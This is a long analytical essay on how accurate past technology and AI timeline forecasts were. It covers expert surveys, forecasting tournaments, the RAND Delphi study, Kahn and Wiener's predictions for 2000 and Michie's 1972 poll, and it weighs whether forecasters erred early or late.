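Levermore (2023) scored the milestones in February 2023. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine by then, and judged that ten had happened. He also calculated the experts' Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and the experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures) if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner.

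The experts were about right on the overall pace, but their score of 0.21 was unimpressive. Ten of the 32 milestones (31%) were met, and giving every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. Nobody could have known that percentage in 2016, and Levermore's method rounded the experts' probabilities down, which made their score worse. Still, their knowledge of which tasks were easier seems to have helped them little. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics.

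Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), found the AI experts surveyed in 2016 about right. He counted six milestones reached earlier than the experts' median dates and six later. His table suggests a less balanced result. The experts had given all six early milestones a date of 2026, so in 2023 these could count as early but not as late. Of the nine milestones with dates before 2023, AI had reached one on time and three up to a year late, and had not reached the other five by June 2023. The experts therefore tended to predict dates that were too early for the tasks they thought were closest, and too late for at least some of those they thought were ten years away.

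Their forecast for competition mathematics was also far too late. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an extremely hard contest for North American undergraduates, in about 34 years. In November 2025, nine and a half years after the forecast, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90. If one accepts the company's result, the ratio of actual to predicted time is 0.28.

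In 2016, the experts predicted that AI would routinely prove theorems fit for top journals by about 2059. *Hurtling through 2026*, a post in the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified. Whether this is "routine", and whether the agents could write the papers themselves, is debatable, but the 2059 forecast now looks much too late.

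### Dates for things that had already happened

In summer 2022 Grace repeated the survey with about 740 researchers, nearly all of them new. Alexander reports that by June 2023 nine milestones had happened earlier than the median forecast and none later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

Some of the milestones that experts forecast in the 2022 survey had been reached before it began. In 2019 an AI called Pluribus beat leading professionals at poker, and three judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The median expert in 2022 expected AI to reach that milestone in 2027. The experts also forecast that AI would write simple sorting programs and group unfamiliar objects into classes in 2025, but the judges dated both milestones to 2021.

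Respondents may have assumed that the survey covered only unsolved tasks and so interpreted the questions as being about something harder. But ChatGPT met five more milestones when it came out about three months after the survey, and the experts had expected those to take between four and ten years. The ratios of actual to predicted time are between about 0.03 and 0.06.

Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but feasible problem, whatever the current year. If everyone did this, the predicted dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, and if everyone had kept to their original forecasts, the dates would not have moved. The median shift was three years. If Alexander's suggestion is right, the 2016 experts did well on some milestones because the number of years people usually choose happened to be about right.

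The surveys' most famous question is when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. This hasn't happened yet, but respondents in recent surveys expect it much sooner than earlier ones did. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in late 2024, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The answers still depend heavily on wording. In the latest survey, people who were asked about automating every occupation gave 2098. Only 10% of those invited to that survey responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

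### Tournaments and commissioned forecasts

Most machine learning researchers have little practice at forecasting, so several groups have asked people who do it regularly. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, the forecasting website. Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear outcomes by June 2023 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Forecasters had given probabilities across a range of possible outcomes, so he checked whether the actual outcomes fell towards the fast or the slow end of the range.

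Prieto found no bias overall, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too optimistic about economic measures, such as technology companies' market value, but chance could explain that. Prieto had doubts about the contrast because one computing measure covered supercomputers used mostly for physical simulations rather than AI, and the number of papers over a few months depends heavily on when conferences take place.

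In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of school competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and about 52% by mid-2025. Steinhardt wrote at the time that the 2025 forecast was much higher than he had expected. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, almost the score forecast for three years later. Progress was slower than forecast, however, on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

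The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to progress at least as fast as what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
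| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal. The superforecasters' median date had been 2035 and the experts' 2030, so the ratios of actual to predicted waiting time were about 0.2 and 0.4. People who focused closely on AI did little better. In early 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave gold by 2025 an 8% chance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected faster progress, gave it at least 16%. Traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*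 came closer as the date approached, putting the chance at 45% at one point after September 2024.

The tournament's participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did. Across all the questions that have been resolved, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of current trends.

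The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that recent results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

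This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later models could score lower on a new set, although the institute says the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or more. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems. The panel had still raised its expectations of AI's effects by spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

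The forecasters who did best on benchmarks were a group who already expected very fast progress. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted AI developments in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, though usually not much, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

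| Measure | At time of forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
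| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Three of the five benchmark forecasts were close or slightly too high, and two were clearly too low, so forecasters do not always underestimate progress, even on benchmarks. Many of these forecasters presumably expected fast progress in 2025 because they had seen earlier forecasts fail. They were also self-selected followers of a website about rapid AI progress.

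### Dates that came too soon

Self-driving cars are the best-known recent case of forecasts that were too early. In September 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would be able to use the company's cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have fully driverless cars carrying passengers by 2021, but in 2022 it stopped backing the company developing them. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. If that counts as success, Brin's ratio of actual to predicted time is 1.6. Under a stricter test, such as being able to buy a car that drives itself anywhere, it is over 2.8.

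Google, Ford and Tesla all wanted investors or customers, so these dates are closer to promotional promises than to forecasts. But many engineers also underestimated how much work remained after a car could handle an ordinary trip. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A company would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to be 95% confident that its cars were safer, so even a million faultless miles would be very weak evidence about fatal crashes.

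In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Hospitals still employ many radiologists, and American training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025. That year Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing.

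He was partly right about images. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. But radiologists also talk to doctors and patients, carry out procedures and combine many kinds of evidence, and someone must be responsible when a diagnosis is wrong. If his claim was about the whole job, its ratio is already close to 2.

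Some forecasts about tests were also too early. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, in three years. It had not done so by June 2023, so the milestone was taking more than 2.3 times as long as they expected. However, leading AI companies have shown little interest in the yearly competition for Angry Birds programs, so the milestone may have been feasible, in the survey's sense, long before then. The policy researcher Miles Brundage was 70% confident that AI would be superhuman at another game, Montezuma's Revenge, by the end of 2017, and 60% confident that it would essentially solve speech recognition. He later marked both forecasts false.

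A more recent example is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its authors belong to the AI Futures Project, which registers its forecasts beforehand and compares them with events, as it explains in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. In February 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They updated the grading in July and found the scenario still ahead of events. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%.

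Forecasters on Metaculus have also moved their date for "weakly general" AI later. The question, one of the site's most popular, is when the public will learn of an AI that can pass a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass a Turing test. According to Alexander, the median fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, rose again by many years for no obvious reason, and fell sharply in April 2022. It moved later again between August 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028, although AI test scores rose quickly over those months. Some of the delay may be unrelated to difficulty, because someone has to run all the tests on a single system. A leading forecaster said in 2022 that he worried more about whether anyone would do this than about whether an AI could pass.

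### Early on tests, late in the world

Many people reconcile these results by saying that AI reaches benchmark scores sooner than forecast but takes longer than forecast to change how people work and live. This is plausible because a benchmark has fixed tasks and quick scoring, so developers can test thousands of changes against it, and a wrong answer harms nobody. Real work often requires many steps that nobody checks individually, so small mistakes add up, as they did in early vision programs.

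Employers have to reorganise work around a new tool, and regulators may have to approve it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls the resulting delay the "diffusion gap", which he defines as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs and actually doing half of them. He thinks there is about an even chance that it will be under ten years. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming useful for them.

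Planned Obsolescence's January forecasts for 2026 gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem in that year's mathematical olympiad, and several systems got perfect scores in July. The forecasts also gave an 80% chance that AI could organise a child's birthday party by the end of the year, but in August the author could not find a clear example. Organising a wedding for 100 guests, which the forecasts gave only a 20% chance, still looked far off. Both practical tasks were still roughly on schedule, because the author had expected them to be hard.

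The evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks is fairly strong up to about 2024. Surveyed researchers, Metaculus users, Hypermind forecasters and the institute's participants all did so. But these results are not independent, since they largely reflect the same failure to anticipate how much language models would improve when companies trained them on more data with more computing power. The 2025 results are more mixed.

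The evidence that deployment comes later than forecast is much weaker. Most of the famous missed dates come from company executives or a single remark, whereas most of the benchmark forecasts are medians of many people's answers. The two records could therefore differ as much because of who made the forecasts, and why, as because of what was being forecast. The systematic evidence is also mixed. The 2025 forecasters expected only about half of AI companies' actual revenue, which measures how much people pay to use AI. They overestimated public concern, though this measures opinion rather than use.

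A division between digital and physical tasks fits some of the results better. Folding laundry is a simple, well-defined test, but automating it took longer than forecast, while paid use of chatbots and coding tools grew faster than expected. Self-driving cars also fit this division. Radiology, Angry Birds and the attacks on image classifiers fit it less well, since they all involve digital work.

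A fairer comparison would use forecasts of tests and jobs made by the same people at the same time. Grace and colleagues collected such forecasts in a 2016 survey. Their respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at truck driving by 2027, retail work by 2031 and surgery by 2053, so the truck-driving forecast can soon be checked.

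## What studies of large sets of forecasts find

Selected examples can make scientists look too optimistic or too pessimistic, so some researchers have scored whole collections of forecasts. Their results mostly support the third view, that the direction of error varies with the problem or that the evidence is too poor to show a consistent direction. The main studies report success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that difference comes from how the researchers defined success, and most of their tests could not detect when a predicted date was later than the actual one.

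### RAND's 1964 Delphi study

The most famous collection of forecasts comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. Its researchers developed the Delphi method to combine experts' opinions without a meeting, where the loudest person can prevail over someone with a better argument, as Gordon explains in *The Delphi Method* (2016). Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers summarise the answers and ask people with unusual ones for their reasons. They then send the summary and the reasons to all the experts, who can revise their answers.

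For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer put four rounds of questions to six panels. They approached about 150 people, and 82 took part. Just over half of the participants were RAND staff or consultants, and the others included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

The science panel's first median date for correcting hereditary defects by modifying genes was 1993, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033. Two rounds later, the median was 2000 and the middle half ran from 1990 to 2010. Answers to most repeated questions converged like this, but that doesn't show that they became more accurate. The median date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 1983 over the same rounds, after Gordon and Helmer reworded the question.

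The table compares some of the final dates with what happened, counting from 1964.

| Forecast | Median date (middle half of answers) | Outcome | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control by pill or other simple, cheap means | 1970 (1970–1983) | US regulators had approved the pill in 1960 | none |
| Automatic translating machines in use | by 1984 | about 2016, without human correction | 2.6 or more |
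| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No power plant by 2026 | over 2.8 |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | Not by 2020 | over 2.1 |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983–2000) | Not by 2026 | over 2 |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | 2000, or 2023 on a stricter test | 1.0 or 1.6 |

The gene forecast was very accurate if adding a working gene to a patient's cells counts. In 2000 French doctors reported that they had used this method to restore the immune systems of babies with a severe inherited deficiency. If the treatment has to edit genes already in the cell, a better date is 2023, when Britain approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease. The birth control forecast may have been about something cheaper and simpler than the pill of 1960. If it wasn't, the panel was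 forecasting something that already existed.

Most of the other forecasts in the table were too early by a factor of two or more. But the panels gave dates for more than 130 developments, many of them space missions or weapons, so these six can't represent the whole study. In what he called a cursory review, Gordon later listed translation among the forecasts that were "on target", and fusion and general immunisation among the big misses, but he gave no dates. Translation did eventually arrive, but not when the panel predicted.

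Gordon and Helmer also asked some panels for the date by which they were 90% confident each event would have happened. These dates were typically 1.8 times as far away as the dates they gave even odds. If that ratio held for fusion and general immunisation, the panel's 90% dates would have been about 2004 for fusion and 2018 for immunisation. So the panel probably allowed too little time for delays, at least on these two problems.

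The study's opening question also limited which errors could be found in its forecasts. Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to suggest breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, so problems the experts thought hopeless were unlikely to make the list. Yet solving one of those problems would have been the clearest sign that the experts had been too pessimistic.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

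In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific experience independently rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a baffling one. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met this standard, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

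The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, direct satellite broadcasts and uses for lasers. They gave their worst to forecasts of human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining. A forecast can fail for reasons other than the difficulty of the problem. The United States tested nuclear explosives for digging, but the idea failed largely because people didn't want the fallout.

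Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their main list of 100 innovations. They also said they would accept even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", on a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities from about 17% to 83%, so they presumably gave each innovation on the main list more than 83%.

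However, a 45% success rate is close to the 50% that unbiased forecasters would get if they named even-odds dates. Kahn and Wiener's mistake was to claim much more certainty than even odds. Albright's method also could not show that any forecast was too late, because an innovation counted as a success whether it arrived in 1970 or 1999.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications came true, compared with fewer than half in other fields (Kott and Perconti, 2018, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*). Albright suggested that the computing and communications forecasts did better because "sustained trends of increasing capabilities and declining costs" were already apparent in 1967. If the cost of a given amount of computing halves every two years, a calculation that needs a million-dollar machine in 1967 will need about $11 worth of equipment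 in 2000. A forecaster could use such a trend to predict that businesses would use computers everywhere without knowing how engineers would build them, but had no similar trend for human hibernation.

This explanation is plausible for innovations that mainly needed cheaper and faster computers. It is less plausible for translation, because no trend in 1967 showed how much computing power translation would need, or whether computing power was what researchers lacked. The Delphi forecasts about translation and IQ tests were also about computing, and both were much too early.

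### Military technology

Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior civilian scientists working for the US Army scored each forecast between 0 and 1, and the average was 0.76. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as achieved if, by 2020, someone in any country had built a working system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, even if no army had used it in battle.

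As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technologies were more accurate. Forecasts about sensing, communications, electronic warfare and similar technologies scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. The difference was statistically significant, but Kott and Perconti called the reasons for it "far from obvious".

The overall score probably makes the forecasters look better than they were. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to assess, which was reasonable but also removed some of the worst forecasts. Some of the remaining statements predicted that a technology would not arrive. For example, one source predicted that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, while another predicted one on an aerial gunship, so at least one of the two was almost bound to score well. The scientists also judged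 the forecasts about two years before 2020, and they gave credit for a technology that had arrived long before the date. Kott and Perconti were senior officials at the Army's research laboratory, which benefits if people believe that long-range research planning works.

On the other hand, they sometimes removed conditions that would have excused a failed forecast. If a source wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough research progress, they scored it as a plain statement that the technology would be available by then.

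They compare their result with that of a smaller study of mental health care, in which experts in 1981 judged whether each of 18 developments would happen within the next 30 years. The experts were right about 13 (72%). Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of skill.

### A test that can catch late forecasts

Fye and colleagues (2013) used a much stricter test, counting a published technology forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast time. A 20-year forecast had to come true in 14 to 26 years, a slippage ratio of 0.7 to 1.3. Kott and Perconti give the success rates as 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. The allowed error grew with the length of the forecast, so the drop wasn't simply due to distant dates being harder to predict to the year.

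Forecasters can do poorly on this test without being biased toward dates that are too early or too late. For example, if unbiased forecasters' errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and two-thirds of events take between half and twice as long as forecast, only about a third of the forecasts will pass.

Fye and colleagues also reported that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time to an event as to underestimate it. This is the most direct support for the third view in these studies. But researchers can measure both kinds of error only for events that have happened. Forecasts whose dates had passed without the event were also too early, so the full set probably leaned towards optimism.

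Forecasts based on expert opinion were the most likely to come true eventually, but forecasts based on quantitative methods had more accurate dates. In the other studies, too, experts often correctly predicted what would arrive but had more trouble predicting when.

### Trends against experts on energy costs

Energy technology costs allow a fairer comparison between trends and experts, because people measure these costs regularly and both can forecast the same number. In 2021 Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon compared older expert estimates for six technologies, including solar panels, wind and nuclear power, with forecasts that simple models would have made from the data then available. They checked both against actual costs in 2019.

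One of the models used Wright's law, which says that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, five doublings cut the cost to about a third of what it was (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The models did better than the experts overall, though both usually underestimated how far costs would fall.

The experts were mostly too pessimistic about these technologies. But participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so the direction of error varied even within energy. Cost trends are also little help with unsolved problems such as fusion power, because fusion power plants have no price history to extend.

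### A spreadsheet error in a study of AI predictions

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published an analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. AI Impacts later found that this result came from a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The column recorded how people had reached their predictions, not who they were. It marked 62 predictions as based on expert authority, meaning that an expert had given an opinion without justifying it further or that someone else had relied on experts. Armstrong and Sotala treated these as the experts' predictions and the other 33 as the non-experts'. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter therefore counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert.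 Five people, including I. J. Good, appeared in both groups.

AI Impacts had sorted an edited version of the data by the forecasters' actual backgrounds, and Armstrong used these groups for a new comparison:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
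| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small but look quite different. Researchers working on general AI gave the earliest dates, possibly because people who expect success soon are more likely to choose that work. Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still tended to favour dates 10 to 25 years away. That finding still holds after the correction, though it concerns what people predicted rather than whether they were right. The evidence that experts forecast AI no better than other people was mistaken, but the study can't show that they forecast it better.

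### Why Muehlhauser learned so little

In an essay on long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser asked how far the organisation could rely on forecasts of ten years or more when making grants. He found past studies uninformative for several reasons, including vague wording and missing probabilities.

Some precise forecasts are also hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, but scorers found two sources that disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and older. Most studies lack a baseline, such as a simple trend or a poll of educated people, so nobody can tell whether the successful forecasts were impressive or obvious. Forecasters had little reason to be careful, because organisers rarely planned to check the results. Without experiments that randomly assign people to different forecasting methods, it is hard to tell why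 some forecasters did better.

The study he commissioned also disappointed him. It covered more than 400 long-range forecasts and scored them all as forecasts about timing. For example, a 1975 forecast described the deep-space antennas that would be in operation in 1985. Those antennas already existed in 1972, so the scorers marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. This kind of scoring can make a correct forecast look much too late.

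He found the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on political forecasts more rigorous, but most of its early results covered five years or less. Experts were only slightly less accurate on the longer of these forecasts. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and how often events happened was about 15 percentage points for forecasts of one or two years and 16 for the longer ones. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported that, in forecasts of up to 25 years, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders.

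Muehlhauser also doubted how well any of these results applied to his own organisation's forecasts, which were about different questions and often lacked useful data on similar past cases. His objections are strong reasons not to rely on a single success rate. The studies still have some value, because two of them, using different forecasts and different judges, found that forecasts about information technology did better than others.

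### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, took a more favourable view in a 2022 essay, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had commissioned a consultancy, Arb Research, to score several hundred forecasts by Asimov, Clarke and fellow science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein. Of the forecasts Arb could judge true or false, about 45% of Asimov's and Clarke's came true, and about a third of Heinlein's. Karnofsky thought this record was respectable for writers who often made bold claims about the distant future, and no reason to dismiss long-range forecasting altogether.

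Later that year Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, argued that the scoring was too generous and that many of the successful forecasts were vague or unremarkable. He examined a different group, mostly from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and found that most had very poor records. He put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7%, although Kurzweil had claimed 86%. Luu thought that people with detailed knowledge of a field did better, and that Kurzweil relied too heavily on exponential trends. Such trends may help predict the price of computing, but not what people will do with computers.

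Luu is right that a vague success shows little skill, but a forecaster with a low success rate may still be skilled. If only 1% of equally bold predictions come true, a forecaster who is right 10% of the time is very useful, provided she doesn't claim to be certain. Neither Karnofsky nor Luu had such a baseline, so their dispute is partly about how hard the forecasts were, which nobody measured.

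### Hard problems, products and trends

None of these studies covers only hard scientific problems. Albright's list includes research problems, products, and things that people could build but might not want. Kott and Perconti scored working military systems, many of which needed engineering rather than a scientific breakthrough, and the energy study measured the cost of technologies that already existed.

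RAND's panel on scientific breakthroughs comes closest to a set of forecasts about when hard scientific problems would be solved. Its final list of 31 items included fusion, general immunisation and a simpler theory of particle physics, but also mining the ocean floor and the use of telepathy in communications. Someone could score only the scientific problems, but many are described too vaguely to tell when, or whether, scientists solved them.

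The reported difference between information technology and other fields is also one of accuracy. Albright's study suggests that forecasters could predict many uses of computers over 33 years, but it doesn't show whether they expected those uses later than they arrived. Of these studies, only the one by Fye and colleagues reports how often predicted dates were too early and how often they were too late, and it combines many kinds of technology.

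## Whether the remembered forecasts are representative

Famous forecasts are a poor guide to what most scientists believed. A forecast becomes famous only if someone makes it publicly and others keep repeating it, and people remember it longest if the problem is still unsolved. All three conditions make striking forecasts more likely to be remembered than typical ones. In AI, a 1972 poll suggests that most computer scientists were much less optimistic than the famous forecasters.

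### Who makes public forecasts

Researchers working on general AI predict human-level AI about two decades earlier, at the median, than other AI researchers do, according to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. Optimists may be more likely to choose the specialty, or the specialists may know more. Either way, they are overrepresented among public predictions, having made 13 of the 41 statements since 2000 in one collection despite being a small part of the field.

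People who expect a problem to be solved soon have more reason to mention a date. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives a hypothetical example of ten people writing books about 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will probably leave it out. A reader who collected predictions from these books would find only dates before 2050.

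People who compile forecasts can make the record even less representative by leaving some out. The entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. A dataset compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, listed Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's.

### Michie's poll

A poll avoids some of these problems because people with nothing exciting to say can still answer it. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Respondents estimated how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence at the adult human level.

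*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the five values on Michie's graph as percentages. The values add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people, and they appear that way in the table.

| Expected wait | People | Share | Date implied | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0% | 1977 | – |
| 10 years | 1 | 2% | 1982 | Too early |
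| 20 years | 17 | 27% | 1992 | Too early |
| 50 years | 19 | 31% | 2022 | Too early, unless recent language models count |
| More than 50 years | 25 | 40% | After 2022 | Not contradicted |

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) used another paper's version of the results and got slightly different shares: 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years and 42% for longer.

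The median answer in Michie's poll was 50 years. Simon had said 20 years in 1960, and in 1970 Good had expected a machine that surpassed people in about 24. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents to the poll, compared with eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the MIRI dataset. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have entered the whole poll in their analysis as a single prediction, which gave it the same weight as one person's forecast.

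Grace wrote in 2015 that almost three-quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong, but the 50-year date has since passed. If human-level AI has not arrived, about 60% of the respondents predicted it too early, half of them by only four years so far. The poll's errors are therefore in the same direction as those of the famous forecasts, but much smaller.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the poll came fifteen years after Simon's speech and six years after the ALPAC report. Some respondents may have been as hopeful as Simon in 1957 and become less so by the time of the poll. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also notes that the poll seems to have offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected 35 would have had to choose one or the other. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether Michie ran the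 poll himself, and he said little about how the respondents were chosen.

Optimists can also be more likely to answer a poll. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, 65% of people from two conferences on general AI replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited AI authors and 10% of a Greek professional association. The conference-goers made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. Their median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, ten years earlier than the median for either of those other two groups.

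### How much hype there was

Muehlhauser concluded that the hype of 1956–1973 was real, but that people often exaggerate it. The dated forecasts by Simon, Good and Minsky are the main evidence that it was real. He also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. This confidence came partly from a belief that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought.

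His evidence of exaggeration includes Darrach's unreliable article, the context of Simon's twenty-year forecast, and cautious statements that people seldom quote. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners for about fifteen years once the partnership was developed, but said the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Claude Shannon, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

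The optimists did not always persuade their colleagues, either. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who later chaired ALPAC, that Pierce's general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. "How long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked. "Will I live so long?"

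Nobody knows what the typical AI researcher of the 1950s and 1960s expected. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications in the field did not discuss how soon human-level AI would arrive. He suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write about it, but apart from Shannon he found no pessimistic forecasts by AI scientists from those years, so this evidence does not show that most of them were sceptics.

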